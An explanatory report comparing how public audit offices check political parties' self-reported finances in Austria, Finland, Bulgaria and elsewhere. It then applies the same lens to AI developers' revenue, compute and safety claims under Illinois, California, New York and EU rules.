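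The number of versions of a party's accounts is a poor measure of its honesty. A new version may correct a typing error or add a missing building, and a party with thousands of local branches has more chances to make mistakes than one with a few offices. A referral is also only the Rechnungshof's opinion that a party broke the law, and the UPTS may reject it.

One decision by the UPTS affects several of these cases. Parties are not fined for failing to report a donation on time if it is no more than €2,500 and the annual report lists it correctly. The ÖVP claimed this exemption for its three small donations in Vorarlberg. On 27 April 2026 the UPTS held that the exemption does not cover donations below €500, as the Rechnungshof notes in the MFG case. The annual report names only donors who gave at least €500 in the year, so smaller donations are never listed and cannot qualify. As a result,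 a party can be fined for reporting a €200 donation late but not a €2,000 one. This is odd for a law meant to expose large donors, and it may explain why so many of the referrals involve trivial sums.

### The Freedom Party's election spending

Parties must also report their campaign spending within six months of a national or European election. The FPÖ filed its report on the 2024 national election in March 2025, with its private auditor's approval, and declared €7,214,682. The Rechnungshof's *Wahlwerbungsbericht für die Nationalratswahl 2024* (2025) describes how that figure changed.

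The Rechnungshof noticed that the FPÖ had declared less for advertising and public relations agencies than any of the four other parties it compared. It asked why in June and again in September. In its second answer, the party said it had found another agency invoice, for €40,800, received the previous November. The party refused to correct the report, arguing that the invoice was immaterial at 0.57% of its total election spending.

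The Rechnungshof replied that the invoice raised the agency figure by 26%, which was material for a report meant to show how much a party spends on each kind of campaigning. Both percentages are correct, but whether an error seems material depends on which total the auditor compares it with. The €40,800 matters to a voter who wants to know how much the party relies on outside consultants, but not to one who only wants to know whether it broke the spending limit.

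The two sides also disagreed about a €66,397 rally that the FPÖ held at a fair in Wels three weeks before the vote. The party had counted only €9,462 of the cost as election spending, arguing that it holds the event every year. The Rechnungshof wanted the full cost included because the party had used the rally to mobilise voters.

On 25 November 2025 the Rechnungshof told the FPÖ that it intended to refer both matters to the UPTS. Two weeks later the party corrected both figures, which raised its declared spending by €97,736, or 1.35%, to €7,312,418. This was still about €1.35 million below the legal limit. The Rechnungshof then had to drop the referral, because the Act lets a party correct its report during the audit.

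This case is strong evidence that the threat of a referral changed the report. The private auditor had approved the lower figure, the party had twice refused to change it, and nothing else in the Rechnungshof's account explains why the party then corrected it within two weeks. The case also shows that a party risks little by waiting, because it pays no fine whether it corrects its figures at the first request or only after notice of a referral.

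The FPÖ did receive bad publicity. The Rechnungshof announced in the headline of its press statement, *Wahlwerbungsbericht Nationalratswahl 2024* (2025), that the party had disclosed higher spending only under pressure. Austria therefore avoids part of the problem with quiet correction, since the public learns what the first version left out. It is hard to say whether bad headlines deter a party as much as a fine would, and they probably deter less when the election is over.

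### The dispute over inspection

The FPÖ resisted harder over its report on the European election of June 2024. It had declared about €72,000 for agencies, again a much smaller share than other parties. It said its own staff did most of this work, but its declared spending on extra staff was also the lowest of any party. The Rechnungshof asked for the documents behind both figures. The FPÖ refused to send them or allow an inspection, arguing that the new powers were unconstitutional. The Rechnungshof (2025) announced that it would take the question to the Constitutional Court (VfGH) and said that no other party had refused on that ground.

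The FPÖ argued that the powers interfered with a party's freedom to conduct its affairs and that terms such as "concrete indications" were too vague. It compared an on-site inspection to a police search without the legal protection a suspect would have. It also invoked privacy, data protection and freedom of expression. A party has reason to worry about a state body reading its campaign contracts and correspondence, because a leak could reveal its strategy to rivals.

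On 18 March 2026, the VfGH (2026) upheld the Rechnungshof's new powers. It reasoned that parties receive public money, that limits on election spending protect fair competition, and that the Rechnungshof may inspect records only after a party has had a chance to explain itself. It rejected the comparison with a police search because the auditors may not force their way in or search for hidden objects. A party that disputes their right to inspect can refuse and have the VfGH decide, as the FPÖ had done. The VfGH ordered the FPÖ to open its records on agencies and extra staff, and ordinary courts can enforce the order.

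However, the VfGH refused the Rechnungshof's request to inspect records about campaign costs that related organisations or third parties might have paid. The Rechnungshof had suggested that someone might have provided agency services free of charge, but had no specific evidence. If such evidence emerges, the Rechnungshof can start a new procedure.

The refusal protects parties from open-ended searches, but it leaves the Rechnungshof weakest where the 2019 video had shown the need for a check. Someone who pays a party's bills directly may leave no trace in the party's accounts, and the Rechnungshof is not allowed to investigate without an indication. A tip from an employee or a supplier could provide one.

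The ruling also leaves a party with little to lose by refusing an inspection. The judgment came almost a year after the Rechnungshof's second request for documents, and the VfGH awarded the FPÖ its legal costs even though the party lost on the main question. Other parties can no longer hope to have the powers struck down on the same grounds, but they can still argue in each case that the indications are too weak.

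### How much the second audit added

Private auditors had approved the 2023 reports of the ÖVP, NEOS and the Greens, and the FPÖ's report on the national election, but all four parties corrected their reports after the Rechnungshof checked them. The check therefore made these reports more accurate, at least where the party did not dispute the correction. This is more direct evidence than most studies of company accounts can offer, because anyone can see what changed and who asked for the change.

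The private auditors did not necessarily do their work badly. An auditor of accounts with tens of millions in income has no duty to find three donations worth €778, and some of the disputes concern the law rather than the figures. A missing property or an unrecorded agency invoice is harder to excuse. The Rechnungshof does not publish the private auditors' working papers, which would show whether they looked for such things.

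Many of the errors may come from the new rules rather than from carelessness or deceit. The law that strengthened the audit also changed the definition of a donation and the details parties had to report, with effect from the same date. NEOS, for example, listed gifts of up to €150 as donations, although they no longer counted as such. If the parties make fewer such mistakes in later years, it may simply be because they have learned how to fill in the forms.

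No comparison group exists either, since the Rechnungshof audits every party with seats in the national, European or a state parliament. Comparing the new reports with those from before 2023 would not help, because nobody had verified the old ones in the same way. The KPÖ has resumed filing reports, which suggests that the law changed behavior, but probably through the new fine for not filing rather than the audit.

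How the Rechnungshof found the errors suggests what it may have missed. It compared annual reports with the parties' own quarterly donation reports, which exposes inconsistencies but not a donation missing from both. Many of its other findings began with outside information, such as the company register, a news report about the rally in Wels or the other parties' agency costs. The three donations in Vorarlberg became known because another audit office had examined the party there. Vorarlberg is one of the smallest of Austria's nine states, so the ÖVP's branches elsewhere may well have overlooked similar donations that nobody has found.

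A party that wants to hide spending can also learn from these cases. If unusually low agency costs attract attention, it can declare an amount closer to the average and leave out the rest. Random inspections would make this riskier, as they did for Brazilian mayors, but the Act allows an inspection only on specific grounds for suspicion. Parliament could let the Rechnungshof pick a few local branches at random each year and examine their bank statements and invoices. Comparing the errors found this way with those the normal audit had found in the same branches would give the first estimate of how much the normal audit misses.

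The audits would also be more useful if they were faster. The deadline for the 2023 reports was 30 September 2024, the day after the national election, so voters could not have seen even the unaudited figures. The parties are not the main cause of the delay since then. The ÖVP's result was published 18 months after the first version of its report. The Rechnungshof took almost seven months of that time to send its first letter, and the party had about 19 weeks in total to answer letters. The results will be available well before the next national election, due in 2029, but the 2023 accounts will be six years old by then.

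## Party accounts in other countries

In 14 of the 27 European Union countries, the public audit office had no role in party finance, according to an earlier survey used in SIGMA's *The audit of political party financing by supreme audit institutions* (2024). SIGMA is a joint programme of the OECD and the EU that advises governments in the Western Balkans and other countries near the EU. Nearly all of the 14 countries gave the task to another body, such as an electoral commission. In eight others the audit office audited the parties' financial statements or reviewed a private auditor's work, and in the remaining five (Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Slovenia and Spain) it also monitored whether parties obeyed the funding rules.

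According to the survey, none of the audit offices could investigate an individual private donation, and only Hungary's could impose fines. Both statements need some caution, because the Austrian Rechnungshof now questions parties about donations of a few hundred euros, and Bulgarian law lets the president of the audit office issue penalties, according to International IDEA's *What power is granted to the institution(s) responsible for examining reports*. SIGMA was told that Slovenia's Court of Audit has a duty to audit but no monitoring role. SIGMA gives no date for the survey, so some of the answers may be old.

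### Finland: the party's own books

Finnish parties and their branches must disclose any donor who gives them at least €2,000 in a year (€1,500 until July 2025), by the middle of the following month. The National Audit Office publishes the disclosures in a register and checks a selection of them. According to its report *Puoluerahoituksen valvonta 2025* (2026), in 2025 the office audited 61 of the 151 bodies it oversees: all nine parties in parliament, two smaller parties and 50 district branches. It audits parties in parliament every year and district branches about every three years.

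The auditors ask for a party's books and look for payments that should be in the register but are missing. They find only money that the party recorded but did not disclose.

After the 2025 audits, the audited bodies disclosed another €189,000 for 2021 to 2024, less than 1% of the €20.9 million that all bodies disclosed for those years. That percentage makes the parties' own reporting look more complete than it was. About half of the support disclosed for 2024 came from one fund that openly finances the Swedish People's Party, and a party is unlikely to forget to disclose a donor of that size. The total also includes bodies that were not audited in 2025, so the missing money must have been a larger share of what the audited bodies had disclosed themselves.

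The National Audit Office of Finland audited only 36 bodies in 2024, yet late disclosures for earlier years came to about €963,000, according to its *Report on the oversight of political party funding 2024* (2025). In 2025, when it did 61 audits, the comparable figure was €399,000. Parties may have learned to report on time, but the auditors visit different branches each year, and one large forgotten donation could account for much of the difference.

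The three-year rotation would allow a better test of whether audits change what parties declare. A researcher could compare branches audited in 2025 with similar ones due in 2026 to see which group disclosed more of its 2026 donations on time. The comparison would be fair only if the office did not visit the most suspicious branches first, which it could ensure at almost no cost by drawing the order of visits by lot.

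#### What happens when a party breaks the rules

One Finnish body correctly disclosed that it had accepted €50,000 from a single donor, although the limit is €30,000 a year. Finnish law sets no penalty for exceeding the limit and does not require the recipient to return the money, so the only consequence was publicity. Another party repaid €4,085 because it had passed too little of its public subsidy on to its district branches.

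Four district branches of a small Finnish party, Liike Nyt, gave the auditors no books, and three other bodies gave only some. *Puoluerahoituksen valvonta 2025* (2026), from the Finnish Parliament's Audit Committee, explains that the four branches had not been active. This is plausible for a party of that size, but the explanation came from the audit of the party itself, and the auditors could not confirm it without the branches' books.

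The office can threaten a fine when documents are overdue, but the deadline runs from the day an organisation approves its annual accounts, so an organisation can avoid the deadline by not approving them. The office has asked parliament to let it demand bank statements or bookkeeping in such cases.

It has also asked for the right to question donors and suppliers. It can currently question only the parties, and it complains that a single media company may know more about the size of their campaigns than the authority overseeing them. In June 2026 the committee repeated its view that this right would make the oversight more credible. The experts it consulted in 2022 wanted to limit requests to cases with a clear and justified suspicion, which would have the same drawback as the Austrian limit.

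The National Audit Office of Finland gets somewhat better evidence from election candidates. After the 2023 parliamentary election, it requested campaign bank statements or similar information from everyone who had to file a disclosure, according to its *Report on the oversight of election campaign funding*.

### Bulgaria: asking the suppliers

Bulgaria already has part of what the Finnish auditors want. Within 30 working days of an election, media companies, polling firms, and advertising and public relations agencies must tell the National Audit Office what services they sold to each contestant. International IDEA's *Do third parties have to report on election campaign finances?* quotes the rule from the 2014 Election Code. The Office can test whether a party's accounts are complete by checking them for each reported sale.

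After Bulgaria's 2014 parliamentary election, information from suppliers showed that 13 contestants had left out a total of 40,474 leva (about €20,700) in spending, according to *Audit Office Publishes Report on Campaign for 2014 Parliamentary Elections*, by the Bulgarian news agency BTA. Omissions were common but small, at about 0.3% of the almost 13 million leva spent by the 20 parties and coalitions that the office examined, or roughly 3,100 leva for each of the 13 contestants. The auditors found larger errors in reported income, with four parties and one coalition misreporting 131,000 leva.

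The low figure for spending has at least two possible explanations. Parties may be deterred from leaving out purchases that they know a television station will report, much as Danish employees rarely hide wages that their employer has already reported. Or parties may be hiding the purchases that no supplier will report. The matching exercise cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

#### What two lists can reveal about a third

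Under one assumption, auditors can estimate how much is missing from both lists. Suppose a party declares 90 invoices, suppliers report 80, and 76 appear on both lists. The party has then declared 76 of the 80 sales that suppliers reported, or 95%. If it declared the same share of the sales that suppliers failed to report, the true number of invoices is

90 / 0.95 ≈ 95.

About five invoices are therefore missing from the party's accounts. Matching the records identified four of them, and the fifth is an estimate of what neither side reported. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, then count how many in the next catch are marked.

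The estimate assumes that the party's omissions are unrelated to the suppliers'. This is reasonable for lost invoices but not for secret ones. If the party also paid for 20 jobs in cash and the suppliers agreed to keep quiet, the two lists would not change and the estimate would still be 95, although the true number would be about 115. Matching is therefore a good test for carelessness but a much weaker one for collusion. A supplier's tax or bank records could help, because a firm that hides a sale from the audit office may still have to explain the money to somebody else.

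It also matters how much of the money the checks cover. At the June 2024 parliamentary election, the audited contestants spent 5.4 million leva, nearly 3 million of it on media services, according to BTA's *June 9 2024 Elections*. Media companies have to report those sales, but the rule does not mention printers, and another 763,000 leva went on posters, leaflets and brochures. The office audited 24 of the 31 contestants. The seven it skipped had only about 4% of the money, so leaving out such small campaigns saves a lot of work for little loss.

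#### The annual accounts

Bulgarian parties also file annual accounts. For 2024, 126 of the 128 parties that had to file did so properly and on time, according to the Bulgarian National Audit Office's *Одитен доклад № 0600100325* (2025). One party mistakenly resubmitted its 2023 figures, and another reported spending that never took place. The auditors tested the accounts of 19 parties in depth.

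| Item | Declared, million leva | Checked, million leva | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| State subsidy | 17.1 | 17.1 | 100% |
| Donations | 11.7 | 3.8 | 32% |
| Membership fees | 4.6 | 1.8 | 39% |
| All income | 35.0 | 22.9 | 65% |
| All spending | 34.5 | 9.2 | 27% |

The auditors checked 65% of all income, but three-quarters of the income they checked was state subsidy, which they could compare with the ministry's own payments. They checked only about a third of the other income. They sampled donations to the four parties with the largest donations and checked every donation they considered significant for the others.

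The auditors found one donation missing from one party's accounts, and no donations from forbidden sources such as companies or foreign governments. This is good evidence that the recorded donations were documented, but weak evidence about unrecorded ones. Undeclared donations were among the most common problems in the 2024 European election campaign, according to BTA's *Audited Parties and Coalitions Spend BGN 2.4 Mln* (2025).

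Counts of violations can make false accounts seem more common than they are. BTA's *Audit Office Finds 205 Election Code Violations in Last Year's Local Elections* (2016) reports that the office found 205 violations at the 2015 local elections, but all of them were failures to send information to a public register during the campaign.

Failing to file has clearer consequences than filing incomplete accounts. In 2016, a contestant who submitted no report after an election risked a fine of 2,000 to 10,000 leva (BTA's *Audit Office Publishes Reports of Participants in Last Presidential Elections*). The Audit Office also planned to notify prosecutors about a party that filed no annual accounts for 2025, its second failure in a row (BTA's *130 Parties Submit 2025 Financial Reports, One Fails for Second Consecutive Year*).

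### Private auditors with a public body behind them

Where the public audit office does not audit party accounts, parties usually hire their own auditors and submit the results to another public body. This brings back the problem of a client choosing and paying its own auditor. IFES, a non-profit organisation that advises countries on running elections, recommends that the public body pay the auditors directly or that the law require parties to change auditors regularly.

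Albania's electoral commission selects at least 20 licensed accountants by competition, the election budget pays them, and none may audit the same party in two consecutive elections. This resembles the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful, although IFES doesn't mention backchecks, which were an important part of that reform. Lithuania puts more emphasis on giving auditors access to data. Private auditors there use the electoral commission's database to check whether a donor may legally give, whether someone is a party member, and what information the tax authority holds. The commission approves the scope of their work and makes the final decision on any breach.

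IFES warns that if no public body does its own checks, each auditor has to interpret complicated funding rules alone, often with no training in them. Austria's private auditors had similar trouble with the new definition of a donation.

In Germany, a private auditor examines a party's accounts and the president of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, then reviews them. If the party cannot explain a suspected error, the president can appoint another auditor. The federal audit office checks only whether the president paid out the right subsidies. The president belongs to one of the parties, which is an obvious weakness, but Germany's rule on corrections is better than Austria's. A party that reports its own mistake before anyone else has noticed pays no penalty, but one that waits until the authorities have found it owes twice the amount it misreported. The Austrian Freedom Party, which corrected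 its reported election spending only after notice of a referral, could not have escaped a penalty under this rule.

The United Kingdom also relies on private auditors for its larger parties. The Electoral Commission publishes the accounts and can investigate and fine parties, but it does not re-audit every party.

In the United States, an electoral body, the Federal Election Commission, conducts the audits itself. It must audit presidential candidates who accept public money. It can audit other campaigns and parties when their reports appear seriously deficient, if four of its six members agree. No more than three members may belong to the same party, so neither party can order an audit of the other on its own, but the commission can deadlock. In the spring of 2025, departures left it with three members, too few to approve any such audit. The commission once selected some campaigns for audit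 at random, but Congress ended this in 1979.

### The case against public audit offices

SIGMA's main objection to using public audit offices is that they would be auditing the parties of the members of parliament who oversee them. In most countries parliament sets the office's budget, appoints its head, and uses its reports to hold the government to account. Members could punish the office for an unwelcome finding, or the office could treat their parties leniently to protect its budget. The office could lose funding for all of its work, while a private auditor risks losing one client.

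The office also risks its reputation. If a party convinces its supporters that an audit of its donations was biased, those supporters may well distrust the office's report on hospital spending. Members of parliament might then ignore its findings on the government. SIGMA thinks these risks grow with the office's powers, and are greatest when it can investigate and punish.

Political pressure on audit offices seems to be getting worse. *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), by the OECD and INTOSAI's development body, IDI, warns that their independence has become increasingly hard to protect. The OECD's *How other actors shape the independence of supreme audit institutions* reports that interviews for the same project linked significant risks with government interference where governments should have no influence.

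SIGMA is also concerned about workload, because some audit offices have to audit every party and every campaign, with no extra money and no freedom to skip the smallest. North Macedonia's State Audit Office audited all participants in the 2024 parliamentary election (*Reports on the Election Campaigns of All Participants*, 2025). Serbia's audit office did 43 party audits between 2015 and 2024, or about four a year (Basta and Medic, *Audit of political parties by SAI Serbia*).

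In Slovenia, the Court of Audit only has to audit campaigns that are entitled to have some of their costs reimbursed, and it must do so within six months of the date for closing the campaign's bank account (Vrabič and Železnik, 2024, *Auditing the funding of election campaigns in Slovenia*). This is much faster than in Austria, but a rich campaign can avoid the compulsory audit if it wins too few votes for a reimbursement.

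#### Hungary and Georgia

The best-known dispute over an audit office's neutrality is in Hungary. In December 2017, four months before a national election, the State Audit Office found that the opposition party Jobbik had rented billboards below the market price. It treated the discount as an illegal donation. The penalty and a matching cut in the party's subsidy came to around 660 million forints, then about €2 million. The office's president had been a member of parliament for the governing party, Fidesz, and Jobbik called the decision an attempt to remove it from the election. The office rejected the accusation and said it had applied the law.

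The Hungarian audit office's finding against Jobbik may have been right, because a billboard provided below market price is a hidden donation, which an auditor should report. But the market price of a billboard is partly a matter of judgement, like the political share of the articles in the Graz magazine. In Austria, an independent tribunal has to approve any fine, whereas Jobbik had no right to challenge the Hungarian audit findings in court. Outsiders therefore had no court ruling that could have shown whether the office was biased.

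Georgia's State Audit Office also had broad powers to monitor and punish parties. By the time of SIGMA's brief, the government had moved the monitoring to a new Anti-Corruption Bureau. This took the audit office out of party politics, as SIGMA would advise, but it put the monitoring closer to the government, because the prime minister appointed the bureau's head. Moving the monitoring elsewhere protects an audit office, but it benefits voters only if the new body is at least as independent.

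#### The Council of Europe's reply

The Council of Europe requires only that an independent body monitor party finance, but according to SIGMA, it has advised countries in transition to democracy to choose the public audit office. It argues that these countries need someone reliable and professional to examine party accounts, at least for a while, so that parties learn to handle public money properly. It considers the extra workload minor by comparison. A new agency would also have to establish its independence under pressure from the parties it was meant to supervise.

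SIGMA answers that audit offices in young democracies are often just as young, and so just as easy to damage. Both sides have a point, and the right choice probably depends on which body in a country is hardest for the government to control. In its principles, INTOSAI leaves the choice to each parliament but says that a public audit office should be able to audit public money whoever receives it. That covers party subsidies but not private donations.

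SIGMA recommends that audit offices audit parties only where the parties depend heavily on public money, and that they examine only financial statements. This would help audit offices avoid trouble, but they would miss most of what voters want to know. If the audit office does not examine private money, someone else with access to donors and suppliers has to.

SIGMA also recommends that audit offices choose which parties to audit using a published risk assessment. This saves work, but parties can object to each choice. Finland's arrangement seems safer, because the audit office audits every party in parliament each year and rotates through the branches. Choosing the branches by lottery would leave the office with even fewer decisions to defend.

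## What AI developers report about themselves and who must check it

AI developers publish reports about their own revenue, training compute and safety. No single body checks all three, whereas most European countries have at least one public body that receives the accounts of every political party. Financial auditors examine developers' annual revenue and regulators can see some compute figures, but most of what the public knows about the safety of AI models comes from the developers themselves.

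### Revenue

Private AI developers usually describe their revenue as a run rate, which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. No auditor signs off on this figure. A run rate can be calculated correctly and still be far above the company's actual revenue for the year. Suppose a developer's monthly revenue grows by $0.2 billion each month, from $1.0 billion in January to $3.2 billion in December. Its December run rate is 12 × 3.2, or $38.4 billion, but its revenue for the year is $25.2 billion.

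The developer also chooses which month to base its run rate on and what to count as revenue. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and passes $80 on to the developer, the developer might count $100 as revenue and $20 as a cost, or count only the $80 as revenue. Accounting rules determine which is right in audited accounts, but nobody enforces them for a run rate given in an interview, so two developers' run rates may not be comparable.

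Private American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, must file audited accounts with the SEC before they sell shares to the public. They can first submit a draft confidentially, so outsiders may be unable to read the figures even after news of a filing. The auditor's opinion covers only the accounts, not a run rate mentioned elsewhere in the same document.

A reader can test an old run rate against a filing by comparing it with revenue from the same months. The developer in the example had revenue of $9.0 billion in its last quarter, or $36 billion annualized, which supports its claimed run rate of $38.4 billion. Comparing the claim with the annual total would make an honest company look dishonest. However, auditors normally review quarterly figures rather than fully audit them, which gives only limited assurance.

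Revenue also determines which developers have to publish a safety framework. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer with an annual run rate of $600 million in December may have earned only $350 million that year and so fall below the threshold. A company that sells little also stays below it, however powerful its model and however much compute it uses.

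### Training compute

The three states' laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but developers can keep a model's actual total private. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to publish information about a new model, including its release date, languages, intended uses and summaries of risk assessments, but not its training compute.

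The Illinois threshold covers computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations in the first run and 4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. A developer that counted only the first run would wrongly conclude that the law did not apply. It would then hire no auditor, so none would discover the mistake, much as happened at the law firm Axiom Ince.

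Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the training time and the compute used in training, for example in floating-point operations. They must give this documentation to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. A developer must also notify the Commission when a model's training compute reaches 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, because the Act then presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Developers must publish a summary of the training data but don't have to publish the compute figure.

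Neither approach requires the developer to have its compute figure audited. A regulator that receives the figure still has to decide whether to believe it and whether the developer has reported every training run.

### Safety claims

Developers make safety claims in several kinds of document. A safety framework sets out what the company will do about severe risks, such as how it will test models and when it will add safeguards. A system card describes a particular model and includes the developer's test results. A risk report assesses the danger from the company's models and how well safeguards limit that danger. The developer's own staff usually run most of the tests and decide which results to publish, though some developers invite outside evaluators to take part.

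Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban resembles the financial concept of a material misstatement, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that ran a respectable test and missed a danger would probably not be penalized, even though its system card would be wrong.

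Some safety claims go only to the government. In California, large developers file a confidential summary of catastrophic risks every three months, according to a guide to the state's SB 53 published on Mondaq. Illinois requires similar summaries about models that developers use internally. Officials who receive the summaries can compare them with the public documents, but neither state requires an outside auditor to do so.

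### Three tasks called audit

Suppose a developer states in its framework that it will test every model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and will add safeguards if a model scores 50 or more out of 100. A new model scores 45, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. An "audit" of this decision could mean any of three tasks.

1. **Checking compliance.** The auditor checks that the developer ran the test, recorded the score correctly and followed its own rule. The developer passes.
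2. **Checking adequacy.** The auditor asks whether the test measures the danger and whether 50 is a sensible threshold. If a model with a score of 30 could already give serious help, the framework fails.
3. **Testing the model.** The auditor runs the test again, or runs a better one. If more skilful questioning gets a score of 65, the developer has underestimated the model, even though it reported its own result correctly.

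A developer's compliance with its own framework is the easiest to audit because the framework supplies the standard. The audit resembles a check of company accounts against accounting rules, except that the developer wrote the rules and so has a reason to make them vague. An auditor can find a breach of "we will add safeguards at 50", but would struggle to find a breach of "we will take appropriate measures".

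Adequacy matters more to the public, but auditors have no agreed standard for it, and competent auditors might reasonably disagree about the threshold. A second team can repeat a test of the model, as with the pollution readings in Gujarat, but the team needs access to the model, and the result may not apply to a later version or to a danger that nobody thought to test.

### What each rule requires

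The table shows the position in December 2026. "Large" developers are those above the $500 million revenue threshold.

| Rule and status | Who is covered | What is checked | By whom | From when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for large ones | No audit required; developers publish frameworks and reports | Attorney general enforces | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
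| New York RAISE Act, signed | Large developers | No audit required; similar reports to California's | State authorities enforce | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, signed | Large developers | Compliance with the framework and publication rules | Auditor chosen and paid by the developer | Audits from January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813, signed | Organisations that want state recognition as verifiers | Their expertise and independence; developers need not hire them | State Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by May 2027 | Loss of recognition |
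| California AB 1405, signed | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law | Auditor registration, independence and reporting | Same agency | Unregistered audits banned from January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to enforcers |
| EU AI Act, in force | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation; the Commission may test a model | AI Office or experts it appoints | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
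| White House accord, voluntary | Six companies that signed | Whether internal controls work as intended | External auditor or evaluator | September 2026 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | The largest developers | Adequacy of safety protocols | Independent organisation | Not law | Not law |

Only Illinois requires independent audits of frontier developers, and those audits must perform the compliance task. The FRONTIER Act would require the adequacy task. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test those models themselves. It also allows the Commission to test them, but does not require it to test every one.

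### Illinois: compulsory audits from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report.

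The same section contains the ban on false statements, so an auditor who reads it literally would have to consider whether the developer's published safety claims are misleading. The audit could then cover more than procedures. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to run any tests, and its guarantee of access to "materials" doesn't explicitly include the model. The Act's section on reporting safety incidents also falls outside the audit, so an auditor could conclude that the developer has a good procedure for handling incidents without checking whether it reported all of them to the state.

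The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased models. The auditor can check that none is missing, but the Act lets the developer set the thresholds. The developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An auditor will need to know which version applied on the day of each decision, because a developer could weaken a promise shortly before doing something that would have broken it.

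Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for financial accounts, but the Act does not identify any for safety frameworks or specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and both conclude that a developer had substantially complied.

#### What the public and the state will see

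The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It chooses the redactions itself, and may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A detailed account of weak safeguards could help an attacker. But the weaknesses an auditor finds are also what a developer would most like to hide, and an outside reader can't tell whether a redaction was necessary.

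Illinois officials may face the same problem. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. In a financial audit, by contrast, the client cannot edit the auditor's opinion before readers see it.

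The developer may also stop the auditor from taking notes or from copying and keeping materials. This protects secrets but makes the auditor's work harder to check later, because the auditor's files might contain little of the original evidence. By contrast, California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years.

#### The size of the fines

Levi and colleagues report that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. If a thorough audit costs more than $1 million, a developer could save money in the first year by skipping it.

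The earlier deterrence formula gives a similar result. Suppose a developer gains $50 million by releasing a model on time and hiding a bad test result. If exposure costs it the gain and a $1 million fine, hiding the result pays on average if the chance of exposure is below 50/51, or 98%. With a $3 million fine, the threshold is 94%. Under the EU AI Act, a developer with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of $600 million, which would lower the threshold to about 8%. These are maximum fines, and a regulator might impose much less. Even at the maximum, the Illinois penalties would deter little by themselves. Lost customers and reputational damage could cost the developer far more if the published report gives people enough information to react.

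### California: rules for auditors before rules for audits

California's SB 53 does not require an audit, but two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 regulate the auditors. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates a voluntary category of state-recognised "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and independence from the companies they assess. They may charge those companies market rates, but their fees can't depend on the result. The law explicitly does not require developers to hire these organizations.

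From 2029, the second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone conducting a covered AI audit to register first. An auditor may not assess its own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not assign anyone to the audit who had a major role in the audited work at the developer during the previous 12 months.

The rule on auditors moving to the companies they audit is weaker. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the developer afterward still has a reason to avoid offending it.

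AB 1405 covers audits of controls "necessary for compliance with state law", the first of the three tasks. An evaluator who only tests a model's abilities would probably not need to register, even though a developer might cite the results as evidence of safety. Reports on covered audits must describe any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, so a reader could see what a favorable conclusion left out. However, the auditor has to give the report only to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require the developer to publish it.

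A developer could commission several audits, publish a favorable one and withhold the rest. If three auditors each have an independent 50% chance of giving a favorable report, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. SB 813 adds an incentive to do this, because if someone sues over harm from the model, a court may treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive. The plaintiff might obtain the unfavorable reports, but ordinary readers would not.

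Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to bring them into effect sooner. According to another guide on Mondaq, the state must publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, instead of the start of 2028. The guide gives two dates for opening the auditor register, May 1 and December 1, 2027. The order also asked a group of experts to consider placing verifiers inside frontier developers to check frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, but it did not make audits compulsory.

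### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles the California law but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and it sets higher penalties for repeat violations. According to DLA Piper, it lacks the whistleblower protections in the California and Illinois laws. That omission may matter more than it seems, because employees exposed more of the large American corporate frauds than auditors did.

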